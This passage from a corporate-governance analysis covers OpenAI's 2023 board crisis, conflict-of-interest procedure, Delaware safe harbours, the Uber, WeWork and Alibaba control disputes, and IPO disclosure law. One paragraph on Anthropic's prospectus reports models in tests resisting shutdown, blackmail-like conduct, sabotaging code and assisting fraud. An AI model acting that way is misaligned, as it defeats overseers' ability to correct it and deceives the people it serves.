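The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had acted within its discretion. It also found that the directors had hurried, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The decision did not arise from worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, so the dismissal is poor evidence that the charity's board had tried to stop a dangerous product.

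Good Morning America (2024) reported that WilmerHale had found Sam Altman's removal unwarranted. The summary of the firm's review says only that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weaker claim because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to.

Taylor and Summers supervised the review. They had taken no part in the dismissal, but they owed their seats to the settlement that reinstated Altman, and a finding that he should not have returned would have embarrassed them. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Outsiders cannot judge it either without the full report.

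The testimony supplied the details the board had withheld in 2023. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever conceded to OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked several claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

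Other witnesses made similar accusations. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

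Even sworn accounts need to be checked against each other. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports Toner saying that the board found out about the launch online. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she learned of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The accounts are compatible, and in both, management had failed to tell her.

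Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These interests are a reason for caution about his criticism of the old board, which helped OpenAI's case. But he also confirmed that he had believed the accusations in his memo when he wrote it, which did not help OpenAI.

The jury decided Musk's case on whether he had sued in time, so no court has found that Altman lied to the board or that the directors acted improperly.

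### Why the board gave way

The most direct evidence is that OpenAI's board prepared poorly for Sam Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale found this, and Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella called the situation "amateur city" and said the directors never explained the dismissal to him.

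The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever believed that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he heard of them. They could still have checked the memo against documents and prepared an explanation for staff. They also lacked a firm commitment from Murati, their interim chief executive, who was talking to Altman about his return while privately supporting his removal.

Employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that investors led by Thrive Capital were close to buying employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the purchase of up to $1 billion of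 stock, and possibly more, was on track again once Altman was back. It closed in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

The share sale gave many employees a strong motive to sign the letter, but that does not prove why any of them signed. Sutskever, one of the signers, testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. A comparison of signing rates between employees who had shares to sell and those who did not would be better evidence.

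The best evidence of personal loyalty is that Brockman and the three others left on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job and before the share sale was in obvious trouble. The letter is weaker evidence. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying but signed it to keep the company from being destroyed, and others may have signed for the same reason.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, about a third of the value that the share sale put on OpenAI. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, so the board could not quickly rebuild the company elsewhere.

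Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup". Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to quit, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The British competition authority examined the same events and also thought Microsoft had influenced them but not driven them.

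Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, and a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Microsoft could have lost most of that return even if it hired OpenAI's staff, so it probably preferred to see OpenAI restored.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees was probably decisive. A board can wait out angry employees who would have to find new jobs one at a time, but these employees could move together, with their chief executive, to a company that had the chips. The board's poor explanation made more of them willing to go. Both money and loyalty gave them reasons to leave, and the public evidence is too thin to say which mattered more.

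The directors could have let the company collapse. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said a lawyer had warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately. She replied that even OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission. Her argument had merit, because a charity's directors don't have to save its business in all circumstances. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at the time. Because the board was divided on this, it could not hold out for long.

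An assessor can look for the same weaknesses at another company before a crisis by asking whether its contract with a major investor bars that investor from hiring its staff, whether a second supplier could keep the models running, and whether the directors have a successor who would stay if employees objected.

### A procedure for conflicted decisions

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest, or a duty to another organisation, could affect a decision they make for the company. Having a conflict is not misconduct. The danger lies in letting the conflicted person shape the decision, and a board can reduce it in five steps:

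1. The person discloses the interest, including how much they could gain and what part they have already played in the deal.
2. They withdraw from the negotiations and the discussion as well as the vote.
3. At least two directors with no stake in the outcome take over, with the power to refuse the deal.
4. Those directors hire their own lawyers and valuers, whom management neither chooses nor instructs.
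5. They record at the time what they knew, which alternatives they considered and why they decided as they did.

OpenAI's old board could have used this procedure when it dismissed Altman. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he discussed her possible removal with Altman and at one point supported it. If Toner knew of this, she had a personal reason to act against Altman first. That would not have made her vote improper, since directors must often judge executives who would like to replace them, but a written record would have helped her answer the accusation that she acted for personal reasons.

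It was more troubling that Altman and Microsoft's executives texted during the crisis about who should sit on the new board. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, used those words about Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud. Nadella opposed her and the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom the board later appointed. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Even so, Altman should not have consulted OpenAI's largest investor about who would supervise him.

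#### Directors who serve both the charity and the company

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of its company, and Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company, so their interests usually align, but they diverge when the two deal with each other.

If the company bought back $10 billion of the Foundation's shares for $9 billion, the charity would lose $1 billion on the sale and recover only about a quarter of that through the shares it kept. The company's other owners would gain the rest. A director who serves both organisations owes loyalty to each and cannot get the best price for both.

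Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only directors of the OpenAI Foundation who do not also sit on the company's board, a separation that the attorneys general required. That makes them the obvious people to decide for the Foundation, with their own advisers, in a deal between it and the company. The company may have more difficulty finding someone independent, because all of its directors could also sit on the Foundation's board. It could appoint two outsiders to decide for it or ask its other shareholders to vote.

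#### Executives with stakes in suppliers

At trial, Musk's lawyers raised OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has stakes: the payment processor Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras, and the fusion power developer Helion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) covered the questioning. The lawyers' suggestion that these stakes affected Altman's decisions remains an allegation. No court has found that he steered a contract to any of the three or that OpenAI overpaid.

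Altman also testified that he had never received money from OpenAI's startup fund and had temporarily held its general partner position because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). Owning no equity removes one temptation, but it makes a conflict of interest worse when the executive owns part of a supplier. If a chief executive owns 5% of a supplier and none of the AI company, and the company overpays the supplier by $1 billion, the executive could gain up to $50 million and lose nothing as an owner. If the executive owned 5% of both companies, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel.

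A ban on all deals in which an executive has a personal interest could prevent the company from using its best supplier, so an assessor should examine how the board approved each one. The assessor should ask for the executive's disclosure, the competing bids, and minutes that record who negotiated and who left the room. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but did not describe the new rules.

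### How Delaware courts review these deals

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware judges normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess an informed decision that disinterested directors made in good faith. This deference is harder to justify when a company has a controlling shareholder, because that shareholder can replace directors who refuse its demands.

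Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that before 2025, judges generally applied entire fairness, a standard much stricter than the business judgment rule, if a controlling shareholder received a benefit that the others did not share. The defendants usually had to prove that both the price and the process were fair. They could return to the business judgment rule only by following *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, which required approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. *Match Group* extended this strict approach and created uncertainty for companies, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026).

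Delaware loosened its rules in March 2025 through the General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025). The act created safe harbours, which are procedures that protect directors, officers and controlling shareholders from damages and court orders for breach of fiduciary duty.

| Type of deal | What protects it |
| --- | --- |
| A director or officer has an interest | Approval by informed, disinterested directors, or by informed, disinterested shareholders, or proof of fairness |
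| A controlling shareholder has an interest | Approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors with power to reject the deal, or by disinterested shareholders, or proof of fairness |
| A controlling shareholder buys out the others | Approval by both the committee and the disinterested shareholders, or proof of fairness |

For most deals with a controlling shareholder, one approval now has the same effect that two had before. Directors must still act in good faith and without gross negligence. At a listed company, a director who meets the stock exchange's independence rules is presumed to be disinterested, and a claimant needs "substantial and particularized facts" to prove otherwise.

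The amendments also limited the company records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Much of what the public knows about November 2023 comes from text messages and a private memo, which a shareholder would now struggle to get before suing. But if a company has kept no minutes, a judge can order it to produce an equivalent, which gives boards another reason to keep good minutes.

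A shareholder counts as controlling if it has a majority of the votes or can choose a majority of the board. A shareholder with at least a third of the votes also counts if its managerial authority gives it power equivalent to a majority. A founder with 28% who controls the company in practice therefore falls outside the definition. *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that this also has a disadvantage for the founder, because only shareholders who meet the definition can use the safe harbours for controlling shareholders.

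On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the main constitutional challenge to the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. As Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* describes, a Clearway Energy shareholder had challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature had taken away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and wiped out existing claims. Because the court rejected both arguments, the amendments can also protect older deals, unless a lawsuit over them was pending by 17 February 2025.

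*Rutledge* upheld the safe harbours, but the court did not decide whether Clearway's purchase was fair or had qualified for protection. Clearway said it would keep defending the underlying claims in the Court of Chancery, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026). The ruling gives little guidance on how careful a committee has to be. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to obtain approval from an informed committee, disinterested shareholders, or both.

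The OpenAI Foundation almost certainly counts as a controlling shareholder despite its minority stake, because it appoints the company's directors. The share buyback described above would therefore need committee approval, a shareholder vote or proof of fairness. Even if the company validly approved the buyback, the Foundation's directors would still have a duty to get fair value for the charity.

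Anthropic appears to have two controlling shareholders: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its board majority, and Founder LLC, through its votes. If Anthropic gave its seven founders a special grant of shares, directors elected by the trust could form a committee to review it, as long as they had no stake in it.

These rules mostly do not apply to strategic investors, because Amazon and Google cannot vote their Anthropic shares and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is below one third. A court would normally give a cloud contract with one of these investors the lenient review, however much the company depends on that supplier, unless a director or officer has an interest in the contract. A shareholder could still sue if the contract broke the company's charter or if the investor had knowingly helped directors breach their duties.

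## Comparing earlier disputes at Uber, WeWork and Alibaba

SoftBank, now a large investor in OpenAI, was involved in earlier disputes over control of three fast-growing private companies. At Alibaba, it was among the large shareholders that learned a valuable subsidiary had left the group. At Uber, its investment ended a lawsuit between the founder and an early backer, and at WeWork, it was sued. Control of OpenAI and Anthropic is vulnerable in similar ways, because it also depends on who fills board seats, whether investors keep conditional promises, and who owns the technology.

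### Uber and the right to fill board seats

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, ran the company until June 2017. The venture capital firm Benchmark first invested in 2011. According to Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017), the firm held about 13% of the stock and 20% of the votes, compared with Kalanick's 10% and 16%. Neither had a majority, so the board's membership depended on a voting agreement in which the main shareholders promised to elect directors chosen by particular holders. Benchmark could name one of the eight directors.

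In June 2016 the shareholders added three seats to Uber's board and gave Kalanick the right to fill them, which he would keep even if he lost his job. Benchmark's entitlement shrank from one seat in eight to one in eleven. Benchmark signed the changes, and its partner Bill Gurley approved them as a director. Benchmark later claimed that the changes would not have passed without its votes. If so, it could have blocked them.

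Benchmark said it had agreed only because Kalanick was hiding serious problems. One was a consultant's interim findings on whether engineers at a start-up Uber was buying had taken files from Google's self-driving car division. Another was Greyball, a tool Uber allegedly used to deceive law enforcement. Kalanick said the suit was "riddled with lies", according to Fox Business' *Early Uber investor sues former CEO Travis Kalanick*.

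The dispute began with Kalanick's resignation. On 20 June 2017, investors with about 40% of the votes sent him a letter asking him to step down as chief executive. Fortune (2017) reported that Gurley had persuaded four other major shareholders to endorse it. Kalanick resigned that evening, but the investors could not remove him from the board, and two days later he appointed himself to one of its three new seats. Benchmark also alleged that he had promised in writing to fill the other two with independent people whom nearly all the directors approved, and then refused to sign the amendment that would have added this promise to the voting agreement.

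Benchmark sued on 10 August in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. It relied partly on Section 225 of the state's corporation law, which lets a judge decide who validly holds a board seat. It asked the court to cancel all three seats, or at least to make Kalanick keep his promise about the two empty ones. Kalanick's lawyers replied that Benchmark was ignoring an arbitration clause, and that he had turned its $12 million investment into more than $7 billion (Fortune, 2017). Fortune's *Benchmark Ratchets Up Fight Against Uber Co-Founder Kalanick* (2017) reports that Benchmark then asked the judge to stop Kalanick filling the empty seats while Uber looked for a new chief executive.

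At the end of August the judge paused the case and sent the parties to arbitration, so no court decided whether Kalanick had deceived anyone. A month later Kalanick filled both seats, which surprised the rest of the board.

An investment led by SoftBank ended the dispute in January 2018. The SoftBank group bought about 17.5% of Uber, mostly from existing shareholders and at roughly 30% below the previous valuation. As part of the deal, Uber moved to one vote per share and enlarged its board to 17 seats, and Benchmark dropped its suit. Based on the holdings in Benchmark's complaint, equal voting would have cut Kalanick's votes from about 16% to 10% and Benchmark's from 20% to 13%. By that measure, Benchmark gave up slightly more voting power than Kalanick, but the three disputed seats mattered much less on the larger board.

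The Uber dispute gives investors in AI companies reason to check who can create new board seats and whether a founder who leaves can still fill them. Anthropic's founders would lose their say over the Class F share if they left, which avoids the arrangement Kalanick had at Uber. But outside investors at Anthropic or OpenAI would find it much harder than Uber's did to force out a chief executive with a letter. Benchmark had a fifth of the votes and a board seat at Uber, while Amazon and Google have neither at Anthropic, and only the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

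### WeWork and the abandoned share purchase

WeWork, which rents out shared office space, published a prospectus for a public share offering in August 2019. It gave the company's co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, 20 votes for each of his special shares. After investors objected to his power and to the company's losses, WeWork cut this to ten votes in September, and then to three when he resigned on the 24th. The offering failed anyway, and the company began to run out of cash.

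SoftBank and its Vision Fund, an investment fund it controls, already owned 27.1% of WeWork when they signed a rescue agreement in October. Bouchard (2020), the judge in *In re WeWork Litigation*, later set out its terms. SoftBank promised $1.5 billion for new shares, up to $5.05 billion of debt financing, and up to $3 billion to buy existing shares from Neumann and other holders. In return, SoftBank and the fund could choose five of the ten directors. Neumann let the board vote his shares, which were 14.1% of the equity. By March 2020 SoftBank and the fund owned 52.3% of WeWork but could cast no more than 49.9% of the votes.

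SoftBank had to buy the $3 billion of shares only if certain conditions were met. One was a deal to bring WeWork's Chinese business back into the group, which SoftBank and the Vision Fund had both promised to use their "reasonable best efforts" to complete. On 1 April 2020 SoftBank cancelled the purchase, partly because that deal had not gone through. It also cited civil and criminal investigations, but the directors who sued replied that SoftBank had known about them, according to Axios' *WeWork board sues SoftBank* (2020).

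Those directors also alleged that SoftBank had undermined the Chinese deal by negotiating with another buyer and pressing minority investors not to cooperate. SoftBank's affiliate, the Vision Fund, owned the shares that WeWork was supposed to acquire, so it could affect whether the condition was met. Such a condition is close to an option for the buyer to walk away, unless someone can enforce the buyer's duty to try to meet it.

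Under the original agreement, SoftBank had to buy the shares before it provided the debt financing. An amendment in December 2019 let it provide the financing first. This helped WeWork, which needed cash, but weakened the position of the shareholders waiting to sell, because SoftBank could now support the company without paying them.

#### Who could act for WeWork

The contract belonged to WeWork, and SoftBank had chosen half of WeWork's directors at the time. A special committee of two other directors, Bruce Dunlevie and Lewis Frankfort, had negotiated the rescue. On 7 April the committee sued SoftBank and the Vision Fund in WeWork's name. SoftBank replied that the committee had no authority to sue and that both men had a conflict of interest. WeWork estimated that the two men and their affiliates would have received about $373 million from the share purchase. Dunlevie had co-founded Benchmark,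 the firm that sued Kalanick.

WeWork's chief legal officer and outside lawyers had encouraged the suit and commented on drafts of it. After SoftBank's executives complained, the lawyers drew up a plan to take the case away from the committee, noting that the company "badly wants to get out of the middle". The board voted 6–2 to appoint two temporary directors to decide whether the suit should continue. At least five of the six directors who voted in favour had their own conflicts of interest.

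The temporary directors concluded that the special committee never had the authority to sue, and WeWork asked the court for permission to drop its own case. The special committee wanted to know why management had changed sides. In August the Delaware Court of Chancery held that management could not decide on its own to keep the company's privileged information from a director.

Bouchard refused to let WeWork drop the case on 14 December 2020. He adapted a test from *Zapata v. Maldonado*, a 1981 decision about shareholders' suits. The company first had to prove that the temporary directors were independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. Even if it did, the judge could apply his own business judgment. Bouchard accepted that the directors were independent but found serious flaws in their investigation. They had concluded that the lawsuit was hurting WeWork's reputation by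 relying on executives whose impartiality was suspect, and had found no documents to confirm it.

He also thought they had misread the committee's powers. The board had delegated all its powers "in connection with" the rescue to the committee, and the rescue agreement required the committee's approval before WeWork enforced any right against SoftBank. Another agreement kept Frankfort on the board until any serious litigation over the deal had ended. The parties had agreed to these terms before they fell out. Without them, the suit would probably have ended in 2020.

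In a companion opinion, Bouchard let the contract claim proceed but dismissed the claim that SoftBank and the Vision Fund had breached a fiduciary duty as controlling shareholders. In October, he had dismissed a similar claim by Neumann because it duplicated Neumann's contract claim. Minority shareholders who rely on a controlling investor's fiduciary duties may therefore get less protection than they expect when a contract covers the same conduct.

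The parties settled in February 2021, shortly before trial, and SoftBank agreed to buy about $1.5 billion of shares. This was roughly half of the original maximum and came about a year late. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether SoftBank had broken its promise.

Amazon's staged commitment to OpenAI raised a similar risk until Amazon paid it in full. Anyone assessing a staged investment would want to know whether the investor can influence the conditions on its own funding, and which directors could sue if it did. OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed than WeWork because their strategic investors do not choose the directors who would decide whether to sue. Their executives might still hesitate to sue a company that supplies their chips. Anthropic also has large cash reserves, so it would not have to accept a rescue on terms like WeWork's.

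### Alibaba and the transfer of Alipay

Alipay handled online payments for Alibaba, the Chinese internet group that Jack Ma founded and ran. Yahoo owned about 43% of Alibaba and SoftBank about 30%. Although these two foreign shareholders held a large majority, Alibaba moved Alipay to a company that Ma controlled. Yahoo got nothing in return at the time, according to the Associated Press (2011).

Yahoo said the transfer happened in August 2010 and that neither it nor SoftBank learned of it until 31 March 2011. Yahoo told its investors in May, and its shares fell by more than 7% in one day. The AP report dates the transfer to nearly six weeks before that announcement, but that is probably when Yahoo found out.

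Alibaba answered that the transfer was lawful and that Alipay needed Chinese owners to be sure of getting a payment licence. The licensing concern might explain why Yahoo and SoftBank could not remain indirect owners, but not why Ma should control the new owner or why Alibaba should transfer the business before agreeing on compensation.

Alibaba had controlled Alipay through contracts, which it later ended. In industries where China restricts foreign ownership, companies often use such contracts to give foreign investors the profits of a business that a Chinese citizen legally owns. The investors' protection then depends on whether the contracts stay in force and whether a court will enforce them.

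The shareholders negotiated instead of suing. A joint statement that Yahoo (2011) filed in May said talks were under way, and the parties signed an agreement on 29 July. Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (2011) sets out the main terms:

- If Alipay listed its shares or was sold, Alibaba would receive 37.5% of Alipay's value, normally at least $2 billion and at most $6 billion. These amounts included a separate $500 million note.
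- Until then, Alibaba would receive 49.9% of Alipay's pre-tax income. New share issues could reduce this, but not below 30%.
- Alipay would process Alibaba's payments on preferential terms, and the directors whom Yahoo and SoftBank had chosen would approve the fees each year.
- Ma and Joseph Tsai, another Alibaba executive, would put up 50 million Alibaba shares as security.

In exchange, Alibaba's board would ratify the transfer, and Yahoo and SoftBank would release their claims over it. The deal closed on 14 December 2011 (Yahoo, 2011), so no court ruled on whether the transfer had been proper.

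The payments went to Alibaba, so Yahoo benefited only through its 43% stake. Its share of the payment on a sale would have been between $860 million and $2.58 billion. In May 2011 an analyst had valued the whole of Alipay at $2 billion. At that price, Yahoo's original indirect interest was also worth $860 million, so the compensation appeared to cover its full value at the time.

The payment would have fallen far short of full compensation if Alipay grew, because it was capped at $6 billion once Alipay was worth more than $16 billion. If Alipay had reached $100 billion, Yahoo's original interest would have been worth $43 billion, but its share of the payment would still have been $2.58 billion. Ma and the other new owners would have kept the value above the cap, whereas under OpenAI's old profit caps the excess was to go to a charity.

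The security also covered only about a third of the minimum payment. Ma and Tsai had pledged 50 million Alibaba shares, which were worth $677 million at the price of about $13.54 a share that Alibaba paid when it bought back 523 million shares from Yahoo in September 2012. They would have had to pledge more if a sale raised too little cash.

Yahoo still did well from Alibaba. It received about $7.1 billion for the shares it sold in 2012 and kept a stake of about 23%. The Alipay terms also improved. In 2014 the parties rewrote the agreement and removed its $6 billion maximum, and in 2019 Alibaba took a 33% stake in Alipay's parent, by then called Ant. But the original transfer had left the investors negotiating to recover part of something they had already owned.

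Alibaba's case differs from an AI company's because China's ownership rules gave Alibaba a regulatory reason, or at least a plausible one, for removing foreign owners. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a transfer to a founder's own company would face Delaware's rules on deals involving conflicts of interest.

### How far a large stake protects an investor

Yahoo's 43% stake in Alibaba gave it votes, board representation and enough bargaining power to get compensation, but Yahoo could not keep Alipay in the group. It avoided a total loss but missed much of Alipay's growth. An investor in frontier AI may be paying mostly for growth of that kind.

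An AI company's main assets are easier to move than a payments business. Someone can copy a model's weights, and researchers can resign, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Shareholders cannot vote to stop employees from leaving, and if a company kept its old weights but lost its staff, an investor could be left with a large stake in a business that was quickly falling behind.

Delaware law gives shareholders some protection against a formal transfer of assets, because a company needs a shareholder vote as well as board approval to sell substantially all of them. This would give little protection to Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. A company might also license its technology to an affiliate on generous terms and argue that the license was not a sale.

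Rights over an asset can therefore be more useful than extra shares. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's models until 2032, so it would keep some access to the technology even if its OpenAI shares fell in value. The licence might not cover what departing researchers built elsewhere, though. The OpenAI Foundation owns a smaller percentage of OpenAI than Yahoo owned of Alibaba, but it is better protected against the sale of material assets because OpenAI needs its written approval to sell them.

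A veto over a transfer helps only if its holder hears about the transfer in time. By Yahoo's account, it learned of Alipay's transfer seven months late, even though it was Alibaba's largest shareholder. An assessor should find out which legal entity owns the model weights and the computing contracts, who must agree before either can be transferred, and how much notice they get. If the company controls an important affiliate only by contract, the assessor should also check who can end that contract.

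### What the three disputes cannot show

None of the three companies had a charity as its parent or a legally protected mission. The people fighting over Uber, WeWork and Alipay mainly wanted money or control, and could settle once they agreed on a price. The OpenAI Foundation could not properly accept payment to give up its commitment to safety, and the attorneys general could object if it tried. These disputes therefore offer no evidence on whether a charity's directors would resist a powerful investor, or whether a mission would survive a settlement.

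The three cases also don't show how often large investors and founders end up fighting. They are well known because something went wrong, so looking only at them would make such disputes seem inevitable. Estimating the frequency would require a list of comparable companies, including the many that never had a serious dispute. The cases also aren't independent, since SoftBank was involved in all three and Benchmark or its co-founder in two.

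All three disputes ended in agreements between the parties, so the main accusations remain unproven. The most useful court findings come from the WeWork dispute and concern who could sue on the company's behalf, not whether SoftBank had broken its contract.

| | Uber | WeWork | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control right in dispute | Kalanick's power to fill three of eleven board seats | The right to enforce SoftBank's promise to buy up to $3 billion of shares | Ownership and control of Alipay |
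| Investor's holding | Benchmark: 13% of the stock, 20% of the votes | SoftBank and the Vision Fund: 27.1% before the rescue, 52.3% by March 2020 | Yahoo: about 43%; SoftBank: about 30% |
| Trigger | Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017 and took one of the new seats | SoftBank cancelled the purchase in April 2020 | Yahoo learned in March 2011 that Alipay had left the group |
| Legal route | Suit in Delaware, then arbitration | Suit in Delaware by a special committee in WeWork's name | Negotiation, with no ruling |
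| Result | SoftBank's group bought about 17.5%; one vote per share; a 17-seat board; suit dropped | Court let the contract claim proceed; SoftBank settled for about $1.5 billion | 37.5% of Alipay's value on a sale or listing, between $2 billion and $6 billion; terms later improved |
| Where the likeness to an AI company ends | Strategic investors at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot elect directors | Strategic investors do not choose the directors who would have to sue them | Chinese ownership rules gave Alibaba a reason for the transfer |

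## Selling shares to the public with a mission in the charter

Benchmark, SoftBank and Yahoo could negotiate their own terms and settle disputes in private. Someone who buys ten Anthropic shares through a brokerage app can't, so American law protects that buyer mainly by requiring the company to tell the truth before it sells. Shareholders who think the company lied can sue under federal securities law. A claim that the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) struck the wrong balance between money and mission has to be brought under Delaware law and is much harder to win.

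### What a prospectus must disclose and who is liable

A company offers its shares to the public through a prospectus, which is part of the registration statement it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must describe the business, the main risks, legal proceedings, executives' pay, the largest shareholders, deals with insiders and the planned use of the money. It must also contain audited accounts and discuss known trends likely to affect results. The company must add any other material facts readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

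Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a material error or omission when it took effect. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

| Who is liable | Main defence |
| --- | --- |
| The company | The buyer knew the truth, or something else caused the loss. Having been careful is no defence. |
| Every director, and the executives who signed | They investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. |
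| The underwriting banks | The same, and each bank's liability stops at the value of the shares it underwrote. |
| Accountants and other experts | The same, and they answer only for the parts they certified. |

At Anthropic, directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust are liable on the same terms as the other directors. The trust and Founder LLC could also face claims as controlling persons, unless they had no reason to know the facts behind those claims. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each agreed to buy 200.9 million shares, so each could owe up to about $16.7 billion.

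Under Section 11, buyers cannot recover anything they paid above the offering price. Suppose Anthropic's shares had fallen to $60 by the time of a lawsuit. A buyer who paid the $83 offering price could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall not caused by misstatements or omissions in the registration statement. A buyer who paid $111.50 in the first trade on Nasdaq would have lost $51.50 a share but could still claim at most $23.

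Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy for someone who bought from the underwriters but much harder for someone who bought on the exchange, because Anthropic let current and former staff and non-founder directors sell up to 315 million older shares on the first day of trading. The seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately, outside the registered offering, cannot sue under Section 11 over those shares.

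Buyers must sue within one year of when they should have discovered the error, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, the three-year limit falls around November 2029. Rule 10b-5, a separate anti-fraud rule, covers speeches and blog posts as well as filings. People who bought on the exchange can sue under it, but they must prove that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

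### Why a warning does not excuse a false statement

Warning buyers that something bad may happen does not help a company that has misstated what has already happened. If a company states in its prospectus that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it skipped the tests on one model, the statement is false. A warning elsewhere in the prospectus that tests can miss problems does not correct it, because buyers would still think the company had tested every model.

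A warning can mislead if it describes a past event as a possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim on this basis. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, and the shareholders said the company already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, then dropped the case in 2024 without deciding it.

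Companies have more protection for honest forecasts, because judges may treat a forecast as harmless if specific warnings accompany it. Congress gave forecasts stronger protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the protection developed by judges for its prospectus.

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that AI models could show "self-preserving behaviours", such as resisting shutdown or conduct "resembling blackmail". BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?* contrasted this with Anthropic's own controlled tests, in which models had sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. The contrast does not establish that the warning was misleading, because Anthropic had reported the tests itself and a model may behave differently in a staged test than in a customer's system. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s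 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the public version also gave recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results. An assessor should compare each risk that the final text says "could" occur with the company's incident records up to 18 November 2026, when the registration statement took effect.

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Delaware's statute requires a PBC's directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but does not say how much weight to give each. It treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Even if directors fail to balance these interests properly, the company can usually shield them from paying damages, because the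 statute does not count that failure alone as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter does.

A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out that the law does not require an independent audit of that report. Some PBCs do seek certification from the nonprofit B Lab.

Charters often state the benefit broadly. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first charter, in 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". A board could use that wording to defend either releasing a model or withholding it, so a claimant would have trouble proving that the board had ignored the purpose.

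#### Who can sue over the balance

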